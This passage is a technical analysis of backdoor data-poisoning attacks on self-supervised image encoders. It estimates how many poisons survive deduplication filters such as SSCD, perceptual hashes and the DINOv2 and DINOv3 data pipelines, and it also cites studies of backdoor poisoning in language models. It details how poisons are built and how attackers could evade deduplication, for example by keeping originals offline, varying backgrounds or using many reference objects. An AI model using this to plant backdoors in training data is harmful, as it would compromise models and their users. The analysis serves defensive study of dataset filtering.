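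For each ImageNet-22k photograph, the pipeline next retrieves the four most similar images from the deduplicated web pool. If the pool still contained a copy of the photograph with a small square on it, that copy would probably be among the four. The clean original also enters the training set, but this does not obviously weaken the attack, since half of the Rottweilers in the main experiment were clean.

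If an attacker takes the original photographs and posts only the patched versions, no clean copies exist online, so *r* is zero and every poison survives this kind of match. The attacker has to take several hundred pictures of the target category. An experiment by Tejankar and colleagues suggests that 700 are enough. They pasted the square on 700 pictures of one dish from Food101, a collection of photographs of dishes, and added them to ImageNet-100, so the poisons did not rely on the crawl to supply photographs of the dish. After training with BYOL, the classifier assigned an average of 3,127 of 5,000 patched test images of other dishes to the target category, against 28 with a clean encoder.

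The attacker needs 700 pictures that look different without their triggers, however, so 700 taken in one afternoon would not work. SSCD sometimes treats different photographs of one scene as copies, so 20 shots of one plate on one table might form a single component, and deduplication would then keep only one of them.

### Triggers spread over the whole image

A trigger can be a faint repeating pattern over the entire image instead of a patch, as in CTRL, an attack designed by Li and colleagues. CTRL converts the image to a format with one channel for brightness and two for color. It changes only the color channels, since people are much less sensitive to small changes in color than in brightness. It expresses each color channel as a sum of wave patterns, using a discrete cosine transform, raises the strength of two chosen frequencies by 50, and converts the result back into an ordinary image.

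CTRL changes an image very little. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), a paper about a defense, applies it in windows of 32 by 32 pixels. If the transform preserves total energy, as the standard version does, adding 50 to two of the 1,024 numbers in a window changes the color values by about √(2 × 50² / 1,024) = 2.2 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255. The poison is then almost a pixel-for-pixel copy of its base image.

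CTRL's pattern repeats across the whole image, so nearly any crop contains it. With poisons at 1% of the data, Li and colleagues report success rates of 62% to 85% on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method, against 33% to 53% for a randomly placed patch. On ImageNet-100, shrunk to 64 pixels, CTRL reached 20% to 39% and the patch 6% to 10%. The ImageNet-100 comparison may overstate CTRL's advantage, because the patch may have been too small. Li and colleagues give a 5-pixel patch as their example, which would cover only 0.6% of the image, compared with 5% in the original patch attack.

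The attacker can also use a weaker trigger in the poisons than in the attack itself, so a deduplication filter processes only the weak version. Li and colleagues kept the trigger strength at 50 in the training data and raised it from 50 to 250 in the test images, and attack success on CIFAR-10 rose from 36% to 99%.

SSCD is trained with color changes, blur and recompression, all of which disturb or destroy a faint ripple in the color channels such as CTRL's trigger. In the model above, *w* is close to zero, so two CTRL poisons should be no more similar than the photographs they came from. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) proposes another trigger that covers the whole image, and the same reasoning should apply to it.

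A CTRL poison and its base image, by contrast, should have a similarity close to 1. MONET's perceptual hash, which takes less compute than SSCD, would probably catch the pair first. The hash is computed on a grayscale version of the image, and CTRL leaves brightness unchanged, so the two hashes should agree apart from rounding. If there is one clean copy of the same size, either file is about equally likely to be deleted, because the two have the same resolution and nearly the same visual appeal.

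Online image processing may hinder CTRL more than deduplication does. JPEG files commonly store color at half the resolution of brightness, which would probably erase the finer of the trigger's two frequencies and weaken the other. Shrinking a large photograph for training would also remove fine ripples. Li and colleagues tested images 32 and 64 pixels wide, and the 2025 defense paper uses 64 pixels for its ImageNet-100 experiments with CTRL. DINOv2, by contrast, trains on 224-pixel crops and finishes at 518 pixels. The pasted square should survive recompression and resizing much better because it has broad patches of color.

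## Poisons that reuse the same reference object

The trigger square covers about 5% of a poison, which is probably too little for SSCD to link two poisons that show different dogs. Other attacks repeat much larger pieces. The attacker combines two things that never appeared in one photograph into a single image so that the encoder learns to treat them alike, and the piece showing the target category can recur in hundreds of poisons. Whether SSCD links those poisons depends largely on how much of each image the repeated piece fills.

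### Two photographs side by side

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) is an early attack of this kind. Its main version doesn't use a trigger. The attacker picks one image, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and wants classifiers to put it in a wrong category, such as speed limits. The attacker joins that image to a photograph from the wrong category, side by side or one above the other, and shrinks the result to the size of a single image. One random crop may show mostly the stop sign and another mostly the speed-limit sign, and training makes the two crops' vectors similar.

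The researchers used 50 photographs of the target category and poisoned 1% of the training images, or 500 in CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded in 8 of 10 trials on classifying everyday objects, 9 of 10 on detecting face masks, and 5 of 10 on classifying satellite images. To make a backdoor, they replaced the single chosen image with 500 photographs from other categories, each carrying a small patch of random pixels. The classifier then assigned 96.5% of patched test images to the target category.

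The trigger-free version produces many exact duplicates. One chosen image, 50 partner photographs and four arrangements allow only 200 different pictures, so 500 random draws produce about 184 distinct ones. Liu and colleagues recognized this and tested a defense that removes duplicates, sorts the remaining training images into 100 clusters by pixel values, and discards the four tightest clusters, one for each arrangement.

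The defense worked until the attacker randomly cropped each of the two photographs before joining them. With crops at a scale of 0.8, the clustering missed nearly all the poisons and the attack still succeeded in most trials. Pixel distance compares pixels at the same position in two images, so a small shift can hide a shared photograph. SSCD is trained to match differently cropped versions of a picture, so cropping should be much less effective against it.

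### Three cut-outs on many backgrounds

CorruptEncoder, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, places a cut-out reference object and the trigger on an unrelated background instead of joining two whole photographs. In the experiments with three objects and 650 poisons, they took backgrounds from the Places365 scene dataset and used a 40-pixel square of random colors as the trigger.

They chose the layout by calculating how often random crops would separate the object from the trigger. Suppose both crops are squares with sides of length *s*. Let *p*₁(*s*) be the probability that one crop lies entirely inside the object's bounding box, the smallest rectangle around it. Let *p*₂(*s*) be the probability that the other crop contains the whole trigger and doesn't touch the box. The attacker wants to maximize

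*p* = (1/*S*) ∫ *p*₁(*s*) *p*₂(*s*) d*s*

where *s* runs from 0 to *S*, the length of the poison's shorter side.

When the object is to the left or right of the trigger, the best background is exactly as tall as the object's box and about twice as wide. The box then fills one half, and the trigger goes in the middle of the other. The same applies when the object is above or below the trigger, with height and width swapped. The program picks one of these four arrangements at random for each poison.

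An example shows why the background has to be small. If an object box of 200 by 200 pixels sits on a background of 400 by 200 and the crops are 100 pixels wide, one crop falls inside the box with probability 1/3 and the other captures only the trigger with probability 0.12, so both happen in 4% of cases. On a background of 400 by 400, both happen in only 0.4% of cases. A larger background would make the object less conspicuous, but the crops would separate the object and the trigger less often. Measured success also peaked when the background was about twice the size of the object.

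Zhang and colleagues used MoCo v2 and measured the share of patched test images that the classifier assigned to the target category. All figures are averages over three trials, and the side-by-side attack used the same three reference photographs.

| Classification task | Side-by-side photographs | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, same categories as in training | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet-100, other categories | 53.2% | 89.9% |
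| Pets | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 44.4% | 89.0% |

The difference was largest for Rottweilers (7.3% versus 90.6%). The researchers attribute this to the background of the whole reference photographs, which recurs across the poisons.

Changing the training so that the second crop always lay close to the first reduced the attack's success rate from 89.9% to 0.9%. This supports the idea that the attack works through crops that separate the object from the trigger.

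The attack can still fail if the downstream classifier doesn't recognize the reference objects. An extended version, CorruptEncoder+, therefore uses 130 of the 650 poisons as support images, which each combine a reference photograph with another photograph of the target category. With five additional photographs, the success rate on Pets rose from 72.1% to 93.6%.

Deduplication would probably remove most of the support images. Three reference photographs and five additional ones make only 15 pairs. With four arrangements of each pair, there are at most 60 different pictures, so removing identical files would delete more than half of the 130. SSCD would probably also match rearrangements of the same pair, because its pooling step mostly discards position. That would leave about 15 images, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether so few would help the attack.

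### Half reference photograph, half trigger photograph

The attack in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), by Chen, Gui and colleagues, again uses whole photographs. They argue that a backdoor can fail because the rest of the image outweighs the trigger. If someone pastes the trigger onto a photograph of a panda, the encoder may still produce a vector that mostly represents the panda.

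They describe this with two vectors. Let *u*, of length 1, be the encoder's vector for a reference photograph of the target category, and *v* its vector for the panda with the trigger. Part of *v* points along *u*, with length α, and the rest, *v*⊥, is perpendicular to it. The cosine similarity of the two is

α / √(α² + ‖*v*⊥‖²)

An attack can raise the similarity by increasing α or by shrinking the perpendicular part, which contains the panda. If α is 0.6 and the perpendicular part has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving the perpendicular part raises it to 0.83 without making the image any more like the target.

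The attacker pastes the trigger in the center of an ordinary photograph, such as one of a panda, and joins it to a reference photograph of the same size, such as one of a dog. Chen and colleagues derive a layout much like CorruptEncoder's, with one photograph in each half of a canvas exactly twice as long as it is wide. One random crop can then show the trigger with part of the panda while the other shows part of the dog, which trains the encoder to discard the panda.

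They compared the attacks on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisons each:

| Training method | Pasted square only | CorruptEncoder+ | Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 55.1% | 84.8% |
| BYOL | 70.2% | 20.4% | 71.4% |
| SimSiam | 51.2% | 26.1% | 97.1% |
| SimCLR | 33.9% | 42.1% | 64.8% |

The comparison depends heavily on the setup. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the pasted square alone succeeded on only 5.5% of images with MoCo v2, and CorruptEncoder did far better than in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The papers use different triggers, and Chen and colleagues measured success at the end of training instead of at the best intermediate point. Each paper's attack beat the other pasted-patch attacks in its own tests, so Noisy Alignment's lead is uncertain until someone else repeats the comparison.

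For deduplication, the number of photographs available matters more than the ranking. Chen and colleagues made about 650 poisons from as many reference photographs and as many photographs to carry the trigger. An attacker who uses each photograph once makes poisons that share only the trigger. If each half of a poison is 224 pixels wide, a 50-pixel trigger covers 2.5% of the picture, so the poisons have even less in common for SSCD to match than those in the Rottweiler attack.

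Their algorithm, however, draws both photographs at random for each poison. If it can draw the same photograph twice, 650 draws would use only about 411 of the 650 reference photographs, and many poisons would share a photograph with another poison. On CIFAR-10, with about 2,500 poisons, attack success stopped improving at roughly 200 trigger photographs and 1,000 reference photographs. An attacker who collected only that many would use each trigger photograph about a dozen times.

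### How much of the picture two poisons share

Two CorruptEncoder poisons that use the same object share many more pixels. With three objects and 650 poisons, each object appears in about 217 of them. The object's box fills half of each picture, but Zhang and colleagues traced the object's outline by hand, so the background shows in the corners of the box. A standing dog might fill half to two-thirds of its box, and a round flower about three-quarters. The copied pixels would then cover roughly 25% to 40% of the poison, which is 10 to 16 times the share covered by a 50-pixel square in a 500 by 200 picture.

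SSCD's weakness with small copied regions, which Pizzi and colleagues acknowledge, therefore hardly applies. Their CutMix training is closer to this case, but it mainly trains the network to place a composite image near each of its two source images. Two poisons that contain the same dog are both composites, and neither is a source of the other.

If SSCD placed an image made from halves of two unrelated photographs exactly midway between them, the image's similarity to each photograph would be 0.71. Two such images with one source photograph in common would have a similarity of 0.50, below the thresholds of both DINOv2's first pass (0.6) and MONET (0.75).

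The pooling model used earlier for the trigger square gives the same 0.50 and extends to other sizes. The object's features have strength *v* relative to the background's, and the two poisons' backgrounds have nothing in common.

| Share of the picture the object fills | *v* = 1 | *v* = 1.5 | *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 35% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

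When the shared object's features are as strong as the background's, no pair of poisons reaches a similarity of 0.6. An object that fills 35% of the picture reaches 0.6 if its features are one and a half times as strong as the background's, while a trigger square covering 5% would need features more than three times as strong. Two poisons exceed 0.75 only if they share a large object with very strong features.

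Nobody has published SSCD's value of *v* for such pictures, and its training gives reasons to expect both higher and lower values. A sharp cut-out of a dog in front of a blurry field probably stands out. But it also looks like the emoji pasted onto training images. These emoji are far more common in training than CutMix, and they teach the network to disregard pasted shapes. However, an emoji usually covers less of the picture than the dog does, and a network that ignored all foreground objects would be bad at recognizing copies.

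The backgrounds could also be slightly similar. Two beaches or two empty rooms might have a similarity of 0.2. If the object's share of the descriptor is 0.5, the similarity between the poisons would then be 0.6. A plain sky or a bare wall would also raise the similarity, as it does for poisons that share only a trigger square.

Most likely, some pairs of CorruptEncoder poisons match at a similarity threshold of 0.6, and few or none match at 0.75. Even if only a minority of pairs match, DINOv2's pipeline may still group the poisons as duplicates, because it links images through chains of matches.

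### What the false matches on templates suggest

The bar charts and quotation cards that Aubin and colleagues found scored 0.92 and 0.91. These results seem to suggest that poisons with a fixed layout would score much higher, but the cards are a poor model for most poisons because they differed in their wording, which SSCD largely ignores.

These poisons differ in their background photographs, and SSCD is trained to tell photographs apart. The cards are a better model for a cut-out on a plain background. If an attacker puts the same dog in the same place on white, gray and pale blue backgrounds, the poisons would be nearly identical and would probably match even at a threshold of 0.75.

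Moving the dog from the left half of the image to the right changes MONET's perceptual hash a great deal but has less effect on SSCD. The quotation cards, which keep the portrait in one place, differed in only 4 of the hash's 64 bits. The charts, which SSCD rated as even more alike, differed in 20. An attacker who alternates between four arrangements therefore gains some protection against the hash but little against SSCD.

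Poisons that share only a layout, with different photographs in it, are unlikely to match. Two Noisy Alignment poisons may both have a vertical seam down the middle, but the seam covers almost no area, whereas the bar charts' template included axes, colors and shapes that filled the picture. Liu and colleagues also found joined photographs through an ordinary Google search, so SSCD would merge many unrelated web images if it treated the seam as shared content. This helps the attacker, because using a single arrangement for all poisons gave Chen and colleagues a success rate of about 98%, compared with 84.8% for random arrangements.

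PoisonedEncoder gave the opposite result. On CIFAR-10, a single arrangement succeeded in 40% to 60% of trials, and all four together succeeded in 80%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to more diverse poisons. Their attack used one chosen image and 50 partners, so varying the arrangement was one of the few ways to make the poisons differ.

### The photograph the object came from

The clean photograph that the reference object came from can link poisons that don't match each other. The object usually fills more of that photograph than of a poison, so the photograph should be closer to every poison than the poisons are to one another.

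If the object fills 60% of the original and 35% of each poison, the pooling model with *v* = 1.5 gives a similarity of 0.67 between the original and a poison, and 0.60 between two poisons. If the crawl contains the original, the original could join all 217 poisons that use its object into one component. The limit of 64 neighbors wouldn't prevent this, because the program also searches for each poison's neighbors, and the original would be near the top of each poison's list.

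The attacker can avoid this by photographing the object and never posting the photograph. Zhang and colleagues took their reference images at random from the test sets of the classification tasks. That would be a poor choice against DINOv2's second pass, which has a similarity threshold of only 0.45 and keeps no representative of a group of matching images. Even with *v* = 1, the original and the poison have a similarity of 0.48 in the model. If the reference objects came from ImageNet's held-out photographs, the second pass could therefore remove all the poisons, including any that match the test photograph only through another poison.

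Each Noisy Alignment poison has two originals, the reference photograph and the photograph with the trigger. In the model, the poison has a similarity of 0.71 to both, so it matches them at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.75. If DINOv2's crawl contains both originals and the program keeps one image from the group at random, the poison has a one-in-three chance of staying.

### Backgrounds that repeat

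Two poisons may be more similar when they share a background than when they share an object, because the background usually covers more of the picture. If the object fills 35% of the picture and the object and background features are equally strong, two poisons with the same object have a similarity of 0.40, while two with different objects on the same piece of background have 0.60. A shared background would also link poisons made from different reference objects, so a few repeated backgrounds could merge the three groups of 217 into one component.

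The link is weaker when the program uses the background differently each time. CorruptEncoder cuts a random rectangle out of any background that is larger than it needs, so two poisons made from one large photograph may show different parts of it. If the object is on the left in one poison and on the right in the other, it also covers different halves of the background.

An attacker with a large collection of background photographs will rarely repeat one. If a program draws 650 backgrounds at random from a million photographs, the chance of any repeat is about 19%. If it draws them from only 50, each photograph appears in 13 poisons on average.

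Deduplication is less likely to match these poisons to clean copies of their backgrounds than it was to match the Rottweiler poisons to clean copies of their base images. For a CorruptEncoder poison of 400 by 200 pixels, the program would crop about 11% of a 1,000 by 750 photograph and cover up to half of that crop with the object. SSCD would have to recognize the original from about a tenth of its area or less, so deduplication should miss this match for most of these poisons, even though it is the kind it finds best.

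## How many poisons are left after deduplication

Most pairs of CorruptEncoder poisons probably score below 0.6, but chains of matches can still join them into one component. A few matches per thousand pairs can be enough to link hundreds of poisons.

### Counting components

Suppose an attacker posts *N* poisons, and each pair matches independently with probability *p*. Let *c* = *Np*, which is roughly the average number of other poisons that each poison matches. One poison survives deduplication per connected component of matching images, as long as the components contain no clean images.

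This is a standard model in mathematics, the Erdős–Rényi random graph, and the expected number of components has a known formula. It comes from counting the components of each size *k*. There are about *N*^*k*/*k*! ways to choose *k* poisons and *k*^(*k*−2) ways to connect them with the minimum of *k* − 1 matches. Those matches all exist with probability (*c*/*N*)^(*k*−1), and none of the *k* poisons matches anything outside the group with probability of about e^(−*kc*). Multiplying these gives the expression in *On certain perturbations of the Erdos-Renyi random graph*:

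components of size *k* ≈ *N* · (*k*^(*k*−2) / *k*!) · *c*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*kc*)

Adding up all the sizes gives

survivors ≈ *N* · (*t* − *t*²/2) / *c*

where *t* is the smallest solution of *t* · e^(−*t*) = *c* · e^(−*c*). The result goes back to Erdős and Rényi's *On the evolution of random graphs* (1960), whose *c* is half the one used here.

When *c* is at most 1, *t* equals *c* and the formula simplifies to *N*(1 − *c*/2). There are about *Nc*/2 matches, so almost every match removes one poison. Erdős and Rényi argue that a new match either joins two components or links two images already in the same component, and the second case is rare while components are small.

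When *c* is above 1, each poison leads on average to more than one new poison, so chains keep growing and one component contains a fixed share of the whole set. Kazimirow (2019), in *On some estimates for Erdös-Rényi random graph*, counts this large component separately, which adds one survivor to the formula.

The table shows the formula's results for 650 poisons, the 0.5% dose in the ImageNet-100 experiments. These figures are calculated from the model, and nobody has measured them.

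| Average matches per poison (*c*) | Share of pairs that match | Poisons in the one large component | Poisons left of 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08% | none | 488 |
| 1 | 0.15% | none | 325 |
| 1.5 | 0.23% | 379 | 187 |
| 2 | 0.31% | 518 | 106 |
| 3 | 0.46% | 611 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.77% | 645 | 5 |

At *c* = 2, deduplication removes 84% of the poisons even though fewer than 0.4% of the pairs match. Of the 106 poisons that remain, about 88 match no other poison.

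These numbers vary only a little by chance. For *c* below 1, *The number of connected components in sub-critical random graph processes* (2024) gives a variance of *c*/2 per image, so at *c* = 0.5 the standard deviation is about 13 around the expected 488.

### Posting more poisons can leave fewer

Since *c* = *Np*, the formula equals (*t* − *t*²/2) / *p*. The numerator is largest when *t* = 1, which happens at *c* = 1. So for a given match rate, at most about 1/(2*p*) poisons survive, however many the attacker posts.

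At a match rate of 0.31%, at most about 162 poisons survive deduplication, and an attacker reaches that number by posting 325. Posting more leaves fewer, because the extra images mostly link the existing ones together as duplicates. Posting 650 leaves 106, and posting 1,300 leaves about 26. For 650 to survive, the attacker would have to post 1,300 and keep the match rate below 0.08%.

This assumes that new poisons match the old ones as often as the old ones match each other. An attacker who makes the additional poisons from new material creates a separate group with its own ceiling.

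### When matches are bunched

Assuming that matches between poisons are independent is convenient but describes real poisons poorly. Poisons with plain backgrounds tend to match each other, so matches are concentrated in groups of similar images. Within a group, some matches delete no additional images because they link images already connected through other matches.

At *c* = 2 there are 649 matches among the 650 poisons, and the number of poisons left depends on how those matches are arranged. If they all fall among the same 37 images, those 37 become one component and 614 poisons are left. If they form a single chain, one poison is left. The match rate is the same in both cases, so it is not enough on its own to predict how many poisons are left.

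CorruptEncoder's poisons group naturally by reference object. If all the poisons with the same object land in one component, and no match links poisons with different objects, then deduplication leaves one poison per object. The published setting has three objects, so three of the 650 poisons would remain.

Whether each object's poisons form one component depends on the spread of the similarities as well as their average. The pooling model gave an average of 0.40 for an object that fills 35% of the picture and has no stronger features than the background. The estimates below assume that the similarities of pairs sharing an object follow a bell curve around 0.40, and that matches within each group of about 217 poisons are independent. If the standard deviation is 0.06, 0.04% of the pairs exceed 0.6 and about 620 of the 650 poisons are left. If it is 0.08, 0.6% of the pairs exceed 0.6 and about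 225 poisons are left. If it is 0.10, 2.3% of the pairs exceed 0.6 and only about 8 poisons are left.

These spreads are invented, and nobody has published the real one for SSCD. But a plausible change in the spread moves the result from "almost all" to "almost none". The threshold matters just as much. At MONET's threshold of 0.75, even the widest of the three spreads leaves about 634 poisons.

Using more reference objects makes the poisons harder to filter out because it raises *m* and makes each group smaller. In a smaller group, a larger share of pairs has to match to link the group together. A group of 217 poisons reaches *c* = 2 when 0.9% of its pairs match. If the attacker has 50 objects, each group has 13 poisons, and about 15% of the pairs have to match to reach the same *c*.

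If poisons share only a trigger square, *p* is probably so small that almost every poison is in a separate component, which may also contain clean copies of its base image.

### The limit of 64 neighbors

The pipeline looks up only the 64 nearest neighbors of each image. This limit changes nothing at the match rates in the table, because hardly any poison would have that many matches. It starts to matter when a large group of poisons nearly all match one another.

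Suppose all 217 poisons with one object match each other, and each has 64 of the others in its match list. Every component then contains at least 65 images, so the group can split into at most three components. In the worst case, three objects would leave nine poisons instead of three.

A split like that requires tight subgroups whose members are all one another's nearest neighbors. CorruptEncoder's four arrangements of object and trigger could form such subgroups, but with 650 poisons there are only about 54 for each combination of object and arrangement. A list of 64 neighbors must therefore include other images, probably of the same object in another arrangement. With several thousand poisons, a list could fill up within one arrangement, and the limit might then leave four poisons per object.

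Missed neighbors probably matter more, because the search is only approximate. If it misses a quarter of the matches at *c* = 2, the effective *c* is 1.5, and the number of surviving poisons rises from 106 to 187. The search is more likely to miss pairs just above the threshold than near-identical ones, and the chains between poisons would consist largely of such pairs.

### Clean images in the chain

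A component can also contain clean images, and then its representative may not be a poison. If the program picks the representative at random, the expected number of surviving poisons in a component equals the poisons' share of its images. The 1/(*r* + 1) rule for a single poison and its clean copies is a special case of this. When a component consists of 217 poisons and the one photograph their object came from, the representative is a poison 99.5% of the time. If the component also includes 400 clean copies of the photograph, the figure drops to 35%.

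Clean images can link poisons that don't match each other. Suppose the crawl holds 10,000 clean photographs of dogs, and each has a 0.05% chance of matching any given poison. A poison then matches five of the photographs on average, and each photograph matches about 0.3 of the 650 poisons. Each poison is therefore linked through the photographs to about 1.6 others on average. This is above the threshold of 1, so a large component would form even if no two poisons matched directly.

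Five clean matches per poison is probably far too many for ordinary photographs, though. DINOv2's first pass deleted about 15% of the pool, which would mean an average of 0.3 matches per image if matches were spread evenly over the web images. Real matches are concentrated in heavily copied pictures, so a typical image probably has fewer. Chains through clean images are more likely for poisons built on stock backgrounds, logos or product photographs.

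### The dose an attack needs

*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), which concerns models trained on molecules, uses "effective poisoning rate" for the share of attempted poisons that get past a filter. This rate is hard to interpret without the number of poisons an attack needs.

For the patch attack, Saha and colleagues varied the number of poisons on ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2 and averaged the results over ten target categories.

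| Poisons | Share of training images | Patched test images wrongly assigned to the target, of 4,950 |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,300 | 1% | 1,683 |
| about 650 | 0.5% | 461 |
| about 65 | 0.05% | close to the clean encoder's 23 |

Halving the dose from 1,300 to 650 cut the effect to roughly a quarter. The ratio was similar in an early version of the paper, which used five of the same ten target categories and trained the classifier on all the labels. There, average false positives fell from 2,383 to 571. The drop varied by category. False positives fell from 2,743 to 184 for the vacuum cleaner, but only from 1,298 to 713 for the pirate ship.

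If the effect keeps falling with the square of the number of poisons, the 438 additional errors at 650 poisons would fall to about 250 with 488 poisons left after deduplication, 110 with 325 left and 12 with 106 left. The same rule predicts about 4 at 65 poisons, which fits the measured result. So for this attack and this training method, deduplication wouldn't have to find every poison. Removing half of them would make a weak attack much weaker, and removing 84% would nearly eliminate its effect.

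Other training methods respond differently to the same dose. With 650 poisons, the average was 830 for MSF, which also matches similar images to each other, and 1,442 for BYOL. It was only 82 for a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. DINOv2 both matches crops and predicts hidden patches, and how its response changes with dose is unknown. Attacks on vision transformers may also weaken less when the dose shrinks, since halving it cut attack success by only about a third in tests by Tejankar and colleagues.

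Zhang and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder's success rate rises quickly with the share of poisons and then levels off. On the flat part of that curve, a filter that removes half the poisons might barely reduce the attack's success. To weaken the attack substantially, the filter would have to remove enough poisons to reach the steep part. Three remaining poisons would very likely be too few for the attack to work, since they would make up about 0.002% of ImageNet-100. Success also rises with the number of reference images, so a filter that leaves one poison per object weakens the attack least when the attacker has many objects.

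### Count or share

All of these doses come from collections of about 130,000 images, but DINOv2 was trained on 142 million. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisons, 650 might be enough at either size, but if it needs a fixed share of 0.5%, it would need 710,000 in DINOv2's training set.

Work on language models suggests that a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisons than on their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) planted a trigger that disrupts the model's output, and trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the larger ones on proportionally more text. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. It did not work with 100.

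*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on one language model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Adding clean examples did not protect the model. Theory on simpler models doesn't settle whether the number or the share matters more. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes some earlier guarantees that are tighter when poisons make up a large share of the data, and others that require only a constant, though large, number of poisons.

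No published experiment appears to separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their share of the data for a self-supervised image encoder. Two experiments by Saha and colleagues come closest. Both poisoned about 1,300 images, which made up 1% of ImageNet-100 but only 0.1% of ImageNet-1k, which has ten times as many categories. In ImageNet-100, the classifier assigned an average of 34% of patched images from other categories to the target category. In ImageNet-1k, where they poisoned all the Rottweiler photographs, the classifier assigned 1,013 patched images, or about 2% of those from other categories, to the Rottweiler.

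That looks like evidence that the share of poisoned images matters, but the larger dataset also has many more dog breeds. The five categories with the most false positives were all dog breeds, and the paper lists the Rottweiler last. If the list is in descending order, the model assigned at least 5,000 of the 50,000 patched images, or 10%, to those five breeds. The backdoor also affected similar categories, so counting only Rottweilers understates its effect.

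Zhang and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder stayed effective when they trained on ImageNet subsets of different sizes. They poisoned the same share of each subset, however, so the result mainly supports the claim that a constant share works across those sizes. Even the largest subset is about a hundredth the size of DINOv2's dataset.

The number of times an encoder sees each poison also matters. The early patch experiments used 200 passes over the data, so the encoder saw the 650 poisons a total of 130,000 times. Training on a web-scale collection normally involves far fewer passes, so the same 650 files would have fewer chances to influence the encoder.

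Poisons that survive deduplication must also get through DINOv2's retrieval step. For its smaller hand-picked datasets, the pipeline sorts the web images into 100,000 clusters and takes 10,000 images from each cluster that contains a match for more than three images of the dataset, up to a million in total. An average cluster holds only about 7,400 of the 744 million remaining images, so a poison that resembles such a dataset has a good chance of being taken along with its whole cluster, while one that resembles none of the hand-picked datasets has almost no chance.

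How much deduplication helps depends on whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisons or a fixed share of the dataset. Under the independent-match model, 650 poisons can survive only if fewer than one pair in 1,300 matches, which an attacker with varied photographs could plausibly manage. For 710,000 to survive, the attacker would have to post 1.4 million poisons, with fewer than one pair in 1.4 million matching. Collecting that many sufficiently different images of one category would be much harder than getting a set of 650 past the filter.

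## Images the filter never compares, and clean images it can be made to delete

The estimates above apply only to poisons that the filter compares with other images. Some training images never go through that comparison, and others change after it.

### Collections added as they are

DINOv2's pipeline deduplicates only the images scraped from the web. Oquab and colleagues also add several hand-picked collections unchanged. Newer encoders copy this design. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents LingBot-Vision, an encoder trained on images selected from 2 billion web images in DINOv2's manner.

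| Collection added unchanged | DINOv2 | LingBot-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k (ImageNet-21k for LingBot-Vision) | 14,197,086 | 13.15 million |
| Google Landmarks v2 | 1,580,470 | 1.58 million |
| Mapillary SLS (street photographs) | 1,434,262 | 1.46 million |
| ImageNet-1k | none | 1.28 million |
| Total | 17.2 million | 17.5 million |
| Share of the training set | 12% | 11% |

An attacker can't poison these collections just by posting images online, because their builders finished them years ago. The attacker would have to tamper with the copy a developer downloads. But poisons added this way would go into training without deduplication, no matter how similar they were to each other.

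DINOv2's retrieval step can also bring duplicates back, because it runs after the filter. For each ImageNet-1k training photograph, the pipeline takes the 32 most similar web images. Oquab and colleagues report 40,997,344 images from this step, exactly 32 times the 1,281,167 photographs. Two photographs of Rottweilers probably share some nearest neighbors, so the exact multiple suggests that the count includes repeats. If the training set keeps the repeats, a poison that survives deduplication and resembles many ImageNet photographs enters several times. If each entered three times, 106 surviving poisons would appear in training as often as 318 different ones.

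Fu and colleagues mention deduplicating the web images they retrieved but give no method or threshold. They might have used a copy detector like SSCD, or only removed images they had retrieved more than once.

### What is known about DINOv3

DINOv2's successor, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), selects 1,689 million images from a much larger pool of about 17 billion in public Instagram posts. Its account of the data preparation describes no deduplication of either the pool or the selection. Meta may still have removed duplicates without reporting it, especially in the part of the dataset built with a retrieval procedure similar to DINOv2's.

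The selection method would thin out some groups of similar poisons anyway. The program turns each image into a vector with DINOv2, sorts the vectors into 200 million small clusters, and groups those into larger clusters at four further levels. It then draws a balanced sample across the clusters. An average small cluster holds 85 images and contributes about 8. If 650 nearly identical poisons formed their own cluster, a similar quota would leave about 8.

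Poisons made from varied photographs would instead be spread across the clusters that hold clean pictures of the same thing. The sampling would keep about one in ten of these poisons, or 65 of 650, but it would also reduce the number of clean pictures around them by the same factor. It would therefore weaken an attack that needs a fixed number of poisons but do little against one that needs poisons to make up a fixed share of the pictures.

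Siméoni and colleagues also add ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-22k and Mapillary SLS in raw form, and one training batch in ten consists only of ImageNet-1k photographs. With 4,096 images per batch and a million batches, the encoder sees each ImageNet-1k photograph about 320 times and an average Instagram image about twice. It would therefore see a poison hidden in ImageNet-1k well over a hundred times as often as one posted on Instagram.

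### Filters that compare only hashes

Some dataset builders use only a comparison that takes less computation. In *ROVI*, Peng, Hou and colleagues (2025) present a million images for training image generators, drawn from the public collections COYO-700M and LAION. They count two images as duplicates if their perceptual hashes differ in at most 10 bits, a rule that removed 31% of the images.

If the hash has the usual 64 bits and unrelated pictures have random hashes, only about one pair in 100 million is that close. Real hashes are less random, but two poisons made from different photographs should almost never match. The rule, like MONET's hash, would probably link a patched photograph to a clean copy unless the attacker had cropped or flipped the patched version. MONET's pipeline first compares web addresses, which is weaker still because an attacker can post the same file at two addresses.

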